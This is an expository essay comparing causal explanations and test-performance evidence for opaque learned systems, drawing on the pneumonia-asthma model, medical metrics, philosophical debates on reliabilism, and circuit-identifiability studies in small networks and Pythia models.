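# Causal explanation and performance evidence for learned decision systems

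## What a causal explanation shows and what a performance record shows

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, lenders use them to score applicants, and social media companies use them to rank posts. Many serve as decision support, where the software recommends or scores and a person formally decides. Often nobody can say in full what inside the system produces a given output, so the people accountable for using it rely on some mixture of causal explanation and performance statistics. A causal explanation describes which inputs and internal parts produce an output, and anyone with access can test it by changing them and observing the result. Performance statistics are rates of success and error measured on a sample of cases, with their uncertainty.

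A hospital that wants software to diagnose stroke may have to choose between the most accurate product, which is opaque, and a less accurate one that gives reasons a doctor can follow. In February 2019, health researchers in Manchester and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put this choice to two citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public who spent five days hearing experts and deliberating. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) lists three imaginary systems, one with 75% accuracy and a full explanation, one with 85% and a partial explanation, and one with 95% and no explanation. A full explanation meant that someone could always trace the reasoning from start to end, while a partial one showed which variables mattered but not how. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability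 in AI decision-making* (2021) that 31 of the 36 jurors chose the 95% system for diagnosing stroke and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. Only 8 chose it for selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme, where 15 preferred the fully traceable system.

Other surveys give mixed results. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, report seven studies with 2,475 participants whose priorities resemble those of the jurors in the medical cases. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). The jurors had to choose explicitly between the two, which may account for part of the gap. The organisers also picked round accuracy figures to make that choice clear, and both the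 ICO and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model sometimes does just as well, so that no trade-off is needed. The jurors also knew that the 95% accuracy figure was true because the organisers had stipulated it, whereas a hospital has only a figure from a test.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Most of the opaque systems are neural networks. A network that classifies images receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each unit in its first layer multiplies those numbers by a set of weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. In the most common design, the unit then replaces any negative result with zero, so a layer with inputs *x*, weights *W* and constants *b* computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*). The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples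 until the scores come close to the labels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a network exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can set any internal value to whatever they like, which is far more than a biologist can do with a cell. They still do not understand the network. The image classifier VGGNet-16, a test case in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, has 138 million parameters, and a single parameter usually means nothing on its own. A computer can use the full list to calculate the output for any picture, but a person reading the list cannot tell which feature of the picture mattered or what the network would do with a picture nobody has tried.

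An explanation of a network has to leave things out to be understandable. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness, which is how closely an account matches the network's computation. A complete description is the most faithful account but is too complex to grasp, and each simplification makes the account less faithful.

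### Explaining the system and explaining the world

People who ask why a system gave a borrower a low score may want to know what inside the system caused the score, what causes borrowers to default, or both. Answering the second question requires a causal explanation of the domain, which the usual explanation methods do not supply. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that by default these methods explain the model, not the world.

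An invented example, based on a pattern they describe, shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a person's savings equal £1,000 for each year of age, plus or minus an amount that depends on how careful they are with money, and carefulness alone determines who defaults. A lender's system computes savings minus £1,000 times age and approves anyone who scores above zero. It predicts well because the subtraction leaves exactly the part of savings that reflects carefulness. A 40-year-old with £45,000 scores 5,000 and gets the loan. An intervention deliberately sets one input to see what changes downstream. If the age is set to 50 and the savings are left alone, the score drops to minus 5,000 and the system refuses the loan.

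This shows that, inside the system, each added year lowers the score by 1,000. But in this country age neither affects default nor correlates with it. If the borrower actually waited ten years, the savings would reach £55,000 and the score would still be 5,000. Anyone who read this explanation of the system as a fact about borrowers would wrongly conclude that older people are worse risks.

It is easy to mistake an input's effect on a model's prediction for its effect on the outcome, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) traces this mistake in business research. A more complete explanation of the model would not prevent it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that even when a model's causal structure is fully known, it need not match the causes in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024)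 works out conditions under which effects in the model can be used to infer effects in the world, with unobserved variables as the main threat to that inference.

The importance of a causal explanation depends on how the system is used. A lender that only wants to rank applicants can manage without knowing why people default, as long as the patterns in the data hold. But a hospital that withholds treatment because of a low risk score is changing what happens to the patient, so mistaking a correlation for a cause can hurt people, as it might have with a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective.

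### How complete an explanation can be

Explanations of a system differ in how much of its behavior they cover. The narrowest kind covers a single decision, such as why a network flagged one patient's scan. A doctor might learn that masking one dark patch makes the network's score drop sharply. Feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output, is a common attempt at this kind of explanation. An explanation of one patient's result is not guaranteed to apply to the next patient.

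Explaining one behaviour, such as how the network detects bleeding in any scan, is more ambitious. Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the behaviour. Even a correctly identified circuit for bleeding does not show whether the network also reacts to the make of the scanner. A complete causal account would show this, because it would explain everything the system does, for every input, in terms a person can follow. Only such an account could rule out an unwanted behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

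Some systems are easy to explain completely. A decision tree that asks five yes-or-no questions fits on a page, and a nurse can work through it with a pencil and get the same output as the computer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the word "simulatability" for transparency of the entire model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes this as a person inspecting the whole model at once and calculating its output. Its experiments therefore cap the depth of ordinary decision trees, since a deep enough tree is as hard to follow as a network.

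Nobody can do this with 138 million weights, so researchers propose a simplified account and test it by interventions. Suppose the account is that a certain group of units carries the information that a scan contains a bleed. Removing that information from the units should then make the network worse at finding bleeds. Copying the units' values from a scan with a bleed into a run on a scan without one should shift the output towards "bleed". If the output does not shift, that is evidence against the account.

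Passing such tests is weaker evidence than stepping through the computation, and how much weaker depends on what the researchers compare. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accounts that only reproduce a network's outputs from accounts whose intermediate steps also match the network's at each layer. If an account matches the network on every test scan but computes its answers differently, there is little reason to expect the two to agree on an unusual scan. There is also no fixed standard for how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right precision depends on the explanation's purpose, so someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs a more detailed account than someone who wants to steer the system roughly. More than one simplified account may also fit the same network, and this problem is sharpest in networks small enough for researchers to search exhaustively.

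### Measuring performance

A performance record can give people reason to believe a system's predictions without explaining how the system makes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a system without an explanation to an oracle. The reasons to believe its prediction lie outside the prediction's content, for instance in the system's past accuracy. People often accept such reasons. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of patients who rely on medical expertise without understanding how a drug works.

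The performance record has to come from cases not used in training. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that a model's performance often appears excellent on the data used to develop it and much lower on separate data, even from the same population. Developers therefore set aside some cases as a test set. The invented counts below are for a stroke system that gives each patient a probability and flags everyone above a cut-off.

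| | Stroke | No stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 135 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 765 | 775 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 765 of 900, or 85%. Overall accuracy is 855 of 1,000, or 85.5%, which is lower than the 90% that a system would score if it never flagged anybody. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes this point about screening for rare conditions, and adds that what a flag means depends on how common the disease is. In the table, 90 of the 225 flagged patients, or 40%, have had a stroke. If only 1 patient in 100 had one, that share would be about 6% at the same sensitivity and specificity.

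All these numbers depend on the cut-off, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. If each stroke patient is paired with each patient without a stroke, the area is the share of pairs in which the stroke patient has the higher probability. There are 90,000 pairs here, so an AUC of 0.93 would correspond to 83,700 of them. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

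A system can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the match between the probabilities and what happens: among patients given a 20% probability of stroke, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have had one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but relying on the model would then steer women with near-certain cancer away from the surgery they need.

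A confidence interval shows how far a figure might be off because the sample is small. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The interval for the sensitivity in the table is wide, from roughly 83% to 94%, because only 100 patients had strokes. The specificity is based on 900 patients, so its interval is narrower, from 83% to 87%.

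Deciding whether these numbers are good enough requires weighing the errors, which is not a statistical question. Van Calster and colleagues insist that good discrimination (the ability to rank cases above non-cases) and good calibration are not enough to conclude that a model should guide surgery. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman who needs one.

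### What the figures cover

A performance figure describes the population from which the test sample came. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, use records of 19,435 patients with suspected stroke in 36 countries. Overall, 9.2% died within 14 days, but the rate varied considerably by country, and the middle half of countries had rates between 4.9% and 9.7%. Testing a model in one of these countries therefore does not establish how well it performs in another. External validation addresses this by testing the system on data from places or times that were not used to build it. According to the studies they review, fewer than half of new clinical models are externally validated, and those that are generally perform worse in the external test. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for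 distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use.

The figure also applies only to the outcome measured. A system's good record at predicting death within 14 days doesn't show how well it predicts disability six months later, even if doctors care about both.

Finally, a performance record applies only to the version tested. Retraining produces new weights, and Alpers and Westphal distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a training procedure that produces a new model every year. The record can also become outdated when the software stays the same, because patients and measuring equipment change, and doctors change the outcomes once they act on the scores. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* concludes that testing is never finished and that more of it is needed, in different places and years.

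Schuster and Boge report an argument that extensive testing can partly replace understanding. They caution that nobody knows how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and varied enough, and networks sometimes succeed on test data for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The property researchers study most is that sufficiently small changes to a given picture don't alter the network's answer. Proving this would not show that a network diagnoses stroke correctly, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) acknowledges that it can be unclear what correctness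 means for a network.

Large networks rarely come with such proofs because, for common designs, the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially in the worst case. The properties Ladner and colleagues set for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, concern only changes to the pixels of individual images. For language models, the number of possible texts also grows exponentially with their length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this makes checking every text infeasible even at modest lengths.

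## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, and the dispute over tested accuracy

In the mid-1990s, American researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others to hospital. One of the models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, although doctors consider them at very high risk. Both critics and defenders of opaque software now cite the case, because the prediction matched the hospital records but would have been dangerous to follow.

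### Eight models with similar error rates

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Medical experts chose 46 items from each record, including age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers fitted eight models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

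One model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Another was a list of if-then rules, and a third was a neural network with about 600 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The researchers compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of patients died in the group that each model rated as roughly the safest 30%. For groups of between 10% and 60% of the patients, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients to establish such a difference, and more than two million for one of the comparisons.

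So the network had no proven advantage on these patients, though it did better on a second set of pneumonia records. In 2015, Rich Caruana, a member of the 1997 team, reported with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks had reached an AUC of 0.86 on the second set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' lead was about 0.02. These figures are dated, because neural networks have changed a great deal since the 1990s.

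### The asthma rule

The pattern came to light in the rule-based model, where training had produced a rule that a history of asthma means a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that the rule described the records correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers give no figures for how many went to intensive care or how many survived. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

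The researchers wanted a model to guide hospital admissions. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores would have withheld the treatment that made those scores low.

The team reasoned that if the rules contained this pattern, the neural network must contain it too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients or deleting asthma from its inputs, but they dropped the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network trained on their good outcomes would recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had the same flaw, but they could see its negative weight on asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

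Later work gave this worry some support. In a talk summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana reports that a newer model also linked chest pain and heart disease to lower risk. The rules from the 1990s had shown neither pattern. Caruana believes the neural network had learned both without anyone knowing, though he infers this from the data rather than from inspecting the old network.

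### A model that people can read and edit

The newer model was a generalised additive model. Like logistic regression, it gives each finding a score and adds up the scores, but the score for a finding such as age can follow a curve and need not lie on a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also let some scores depend on two findings together. For a patient with findings *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the probability of death *p* satisfies

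log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one finding, and each *f*ᵢⱼ gives the extra score for a pair of findings. A graph can show each curve, and a heat map can show the scores for each pair.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. If about 10% of patients die, the baseline is about −2.2. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all the patient's other scores were zero, the total would be −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance of death. Anyone can repeat this sum for any patient. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 findings and ten for pairs of findings.

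One graph showed asthma lowering the risk score. An expert can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The scores in each graph average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing these graphs.

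The additive model was readable and no less accurate than the other models in the results table. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.849 for the best opaque method and 0.843 for logistic regression, though the table leaves out neural networks. The graphs also showed oddities that can't be seen in an AUC. Hospitals had recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. The risk curve for age jumped at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently.

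The 56 graphs give anyone willing to go through them a close to complete causal account of the system, but they do not explain causes in the domain. The asthma graph shows that asthma lowers the score, but people who knew how hospitals worked had to supply the reason. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as causes, because retraining the model with a finding added or removed would change some of the other graphs. Larger models are also harder to read in full. Their model of hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrate it with six terms for each of three patients.

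### London's case for tested accuracy

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a different lesson from the asthma case. He begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry a load because engineers know most of the relevant causes. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain why it stabilises mood.

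Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, which harmed patients and used up scarce resources. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use.

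London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, evidence that something works should count for more than an account of how it works. A less accurate system misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests, so choosing it for its simplicity harms patients unless some other benefit makes up for the loss. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, later applied the phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy.

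London thinks a system needs more than a good test score. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which developers have validated it. He also asks for tests on varied data, a prospective trial against existing care, and continued checks afterwards. His example of a prospective trial is that of an eye-screening device, which has its own section below.

A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not, so it measures what happens when doctors intervene. A test on stored records measures only how well predictions match outcomes that the predictions did not influence. The history of aspirin therefore supports running trials of software in use more than it supports trusting high accuracy on a test set.

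London argues that the model's asthma finding correctly answered the question its data could answer, which was who is likely to die given the care that hospitals normally provide. The finding was wrong only as an answer to the causal question of what would happen to patients with asthma without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, largely agrees, and describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. They disagree about the remedy, since London wants developers to match the data to the decision, while Caruana wants a model that people can read.

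### Would testing have revealed the danger?

A hypothetical example shows how an ordinary accuracy test treats the asthma pattern. Suppose 440 of the 4,000 patients in a test set died. The set includes 160 people with asthma, all of whom went to intensive care. Eight of them died, but 32 would have died if they had stayed at home. The test compares two models. One contains the asthma pattern. An editor has removed the pattern from the other, so it gives the asthma patients the average risk of 11%.

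| | Deaths predicted among the 160 | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all went home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Edited model | 18 | 8 | 32 |

The edited model looks worse because it predicts 18 deaths, but the records show 8. A developer who relied on the test results would keep the dangerous version. External validation would not help if the other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

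Cooper and colleagues had seen the problem in general terms. Their data covered only people in hospital, so they had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This supports London's argument, since anyone who compared the data with the intended use could see that the test did not cover that use, without looking inside a model. But the assumption could hold for most patients and fail for a few. Stating it did not reveal which few, and it took a readable rule to identify patients with asthma.

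London suggests that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care if the records had described each patient's treatment more fully. But the records would also need to include enough asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. If nearly all of them received it, the system would have few untreated cases to learn from, and those would probably be the mildest.

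A better test is the trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed, which would randomly assign some doctors to use the software and compare how their patients fared with the patients of doctors without it. In the made-up example, suppose that each group has 4,000 patients and that the software's only effect is to send the 160 asthma patients home. Deaths would rise from 440 to 464. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time even if the software had no effect, so the trial could easily miss the harm. Comparing only the asthma patients would reveal 32 deaths with the software against 8 without it, but someone would have to think of making that comparison. A doctor probably would for asthma, and might well ignore the low score too, so patterns that nobody suspects are a greater risk.

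Researchers can study a prediction rule in use. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used data on 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes. Later studies of the rule at 36 sites in five countries found that it improved care.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán offers a more general theory than London's of when people should believe an opaque system, which he calls computational reliabilism. It builds on the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time.

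Durán lists three types of evidence, or "reliability indicators", for judging whether an algorithm meets this standard:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, and also the quality of the data, the code and the testing.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the system draws on established theories and expert knowledge.
- The social construction of reliability is the process by which researchers and other communities debate, replicate, and accept or reject the results.

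Durán uses a face classifier as an example of why technical performance is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. They reported an AUC of about 0.95. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original result was not just due to memorising the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions that the classifier does not take into account.

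His example of useful debate concerns baricitinib, an arthritis drug that a system from the company BenevolentAI identified as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses, and the team behind the finding largely accepted the concern.

The asthma model is a hard case for the theory. Durán accepts that it was statistically accurate and had indicators of technical performance and scientific practice. He argues that it failed because doctors assumed the score compared patients who received equal care. But people could object to the asthma pattern only because they had seen it in a readable rule, and the neural network alone would have given them nothing specific to debate.

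An earlier version of the theory partly allows for this. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability. They object mainly to using a separate program to explain an opaque one, since the second program may be just as opaque. That objection does not apply to an additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

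Durán concedes that the theory does not settle how much weight each indicator should get, so a hospital could not use it to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, try to make it more practical. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process of forming a belief, including how a person reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious.

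The pneumonia score fits this description well. A doctor who takes a low score to mean that a patient is likely to survive with the usual hospital care will mostly be right, but will sometimes be badly wrong to conclude that the patient would be safe at home.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. Because most users cannot check a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a list of the main design choices, the system's parts and how they interact, the problems they expect and the steps taken against them. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that this brings back some of the transparency that reliabilism is meant to avoid. For the pneumonia project, such a list would have shown that the data came only from people in hospital. It would not have shown the asthma pattern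 unless the developers had already found it.

### Accuracy and what happens to patients

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the history of drugs like aspirin counts strongly against banning opaque systems altogether. They object to putting accuracy first in every case, because a more accurate system helps patients only if clinicians use it well. Research they cite finds that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are more likely to do so when they are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when they find it opaque.

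Suppose an opaque system detects 95 of 100 cancers, but doctors act on only 70% of its warnings. A readable system detects 90, and doctors act on 90% of its warnings. If the doctors would have missed all 100 cancers on their own, they would treat about 67 with the opaque system and 81 with the readable one.

Some users also care less about accuracy than London supposes. In a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge themselves. Hatherley and colleagues add that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may often be unnecessary, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The pneumonia results are consistent with their claim.

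But Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, readable system, so their argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does. London warns that readability also carries a risk, because people who can follow a model's associations may mistake them for causes and act on them.

### When a track record stops holding

Past accuracy doesn't show when a model's predictions will stop being reliable. The low death rate among asthma patients depended on hospitals sending them to intensive care. If hospitals had changed that policy, perhaps because of the model's own scores, the predictions would have failed for these patients. Nobody could have learned this from the 4,352 test cases alone, but someone who knew about the role of intensive care could have predicted it. Drugs are less prone to this problem because an aspirin tablet contains the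 same molecule everywhere, while a prediction can depend on how local doctors treat patients and keep records.

Durán defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs and insists that this is more than a track record, but much of the evidence for such a tendency has to come from past cases. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' choices. A sepsis alert described in a later section also did worse in new hospitals than its developer had reported.

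London's answer is to test each system outside its normal conditions to find where it fails, and to keep auditing it. These tests can reveal only the failures that someone thinks to test for. Audits can catch others, but only after they have begun, which is a serious drawback when a patient wrongly sent home could die.

Schmidt and Blatt cite the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's related point that assessors need some knowledge of a system's inner workings to know what kinds of error to expect. In the asthma case, assessors would also have needed to know how hospitals treated asthma.

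### Whether patients have a right to reasons

Some critics hold that doctors owe patients reasons no matter how accurate the software is. Durán and Jongsma reply by separating trust in an output from the decision to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, and neither the data nor an explanation of the algorithm can show which of them is right.

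On this view, doctors should explain the possible treatments, with their risks and side effects, which they can do without explaining the algorithm. A system that offers only one treatment threatens a patient's autonomy even if everyone understands how it works.

This reply works better for a patient who accepts the prediction and wants to choose a treatment than for one who doubts the prediction. A woman with asthma whose doctor is sending her home might ask why her risk is low. The doctor could truthfully say that patients like her usually survive, but the full reason is that they usually get intensive care, which gives her a good argument for staying. Asking for reasons would have exposed the error, so giving them does more than show respect for the patient.

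### Human experts are opaque too

London also argues that critics hold software to a standard that doctors do not meet. Doctors routinely judge how a patient's age or other illnesses might change a treatment's effect, often with little trial evidence. Their colleagues cannot inspect the associations behind these judgements, and two equally qualified doctors may disagree.

The doctor's own account may not help much. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and co-authors as saying that people are often mistaken about how they reached a decision and invent reasons afterwards. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known demonstration in 1977. Shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have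 mattered.

Durán and Jongsma draw on Zerilli and co-authors to argue against holding medical software to stricter standards of transparency than people. They also point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they do not fully understand. This comparison is weaker than the one with people because engineers understand the scanners, whereas often nobody can explain a large neural network's outputs.

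The similarity between doctors and software has other limits. Doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care because they knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, and the good results did not persuade them to stop. Their judgement may have been opaque in its details, but it drew on causal knowledge the model lacked. Colleagues can also question a doctor and point out facts the doctor has overlooked. A model repeats its mistakes in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another.

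Developers can run a model on thousands of past cases, measure its errors and correct it, which London counts as an advantage over the judgement of expert clinicians. If a model clearly beats doctors at the task a hospital wants it for, the doctors' ability to explain their decisions is a weak reason to prefer them, especially if they make up some of those explanations afterwards. Cooper and colleagues compared their models only with each other, so their results do not show whether any of the models would have made better admission decisions than the doctors.

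## Small networks: how many causal explanations fit, and what they can prove

The pneumonia researchers gave up a neural network with about 600 weights because they could not tell what it had learned. In a much smaller network, researchers can list every possible explanation of a given type and test them all. They can then check whether the evidence and the chosen criteria single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. So far, the evidence and criteria have usually not been enough to single one out.

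### Two orders of search

To explain a network's behaviour, researchers need an algorithm that a person can follow and a set of units that carries it out. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers on its own, then work out what each unit in it computes. Others start with a plausible algorithm and look for units whose values match its intermediate steps.

A small invented network illustrates both approaches. Its inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and it should answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is known as XOR, short for "exclusive or". The network has three units, two of them identical:

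*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*), *h*₂ = *h*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 2*h*₃, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Someone looking for a circuit would delete units and see whether the answers change. Without *h*₃, the output for two 1s rises from −2 to 0, which still counts as a 0. The units *h*₁ and *h*₂ therefore form a perfect circuit. So do *h*₁ and *h*₃, and so does the whole network.

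Someone starting with an algorithm might propose that the network computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first statement is true. Under this proposal, *h*₁ represents "at least one", and *h*₂ and *h*₃ together represent "both". An interchange intervention tests this mapping by running the network on one input while replacing some units' values with those from a run on another. Suppose both inputs are 0, and *h*₁ gets the value 2 from a run in which both were 1. In the algorithm, "at least one" becomes true and "both" stays false, so the output should be 1. The network outputs 2, which counts as a 1, so the two agree. The mapping is perfect if they agree for every pair of runs and every step of the algorithm.

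The test can also reject an algorithm. XOR is true if "*a* but not *b*" or "*b* but not *a*" is true, so a network could compute those two statements instead. This network does not, because its units have the same values whether *a* or *b* is the 1.

### Counting the explanations of one network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues carried out both kinds of search exhaustively on tiny networks trained on logical functions. One network trained on XOR contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from algorithms did not produce a unique explanation either, since two candidate algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network.

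More test cases would not have helped, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every perfect circuit gets all four right.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the counts grew dramatically with network size. The counts fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, perhaps because the tasks compete for the same units and leave fewer alternative paths through the network.

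Many explanations can fit a network without differing much. In the invented network, two of the three circuits differ only in which of two identical units they include, and few people would call them rival explanations. But the candidate algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested describe different procedures, and more than one of them could pass the interchange test on the same network. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how the network works.

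### Seventy-five circuits in five language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use automated methods that return one circuit per run. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran one such method 75 times on five language models from the openly published Pythia family. The five models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The models had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten filler words and the same five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, using fresh words each time.

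The extraction method starts with every connection between the model's components. It replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from a prompt whose repeated words have been swapped for random ones. It discards the connection if the model's output barely changes, then tries the next. In the largest model, it kept about 2.8% of roughly 80,000 connections.

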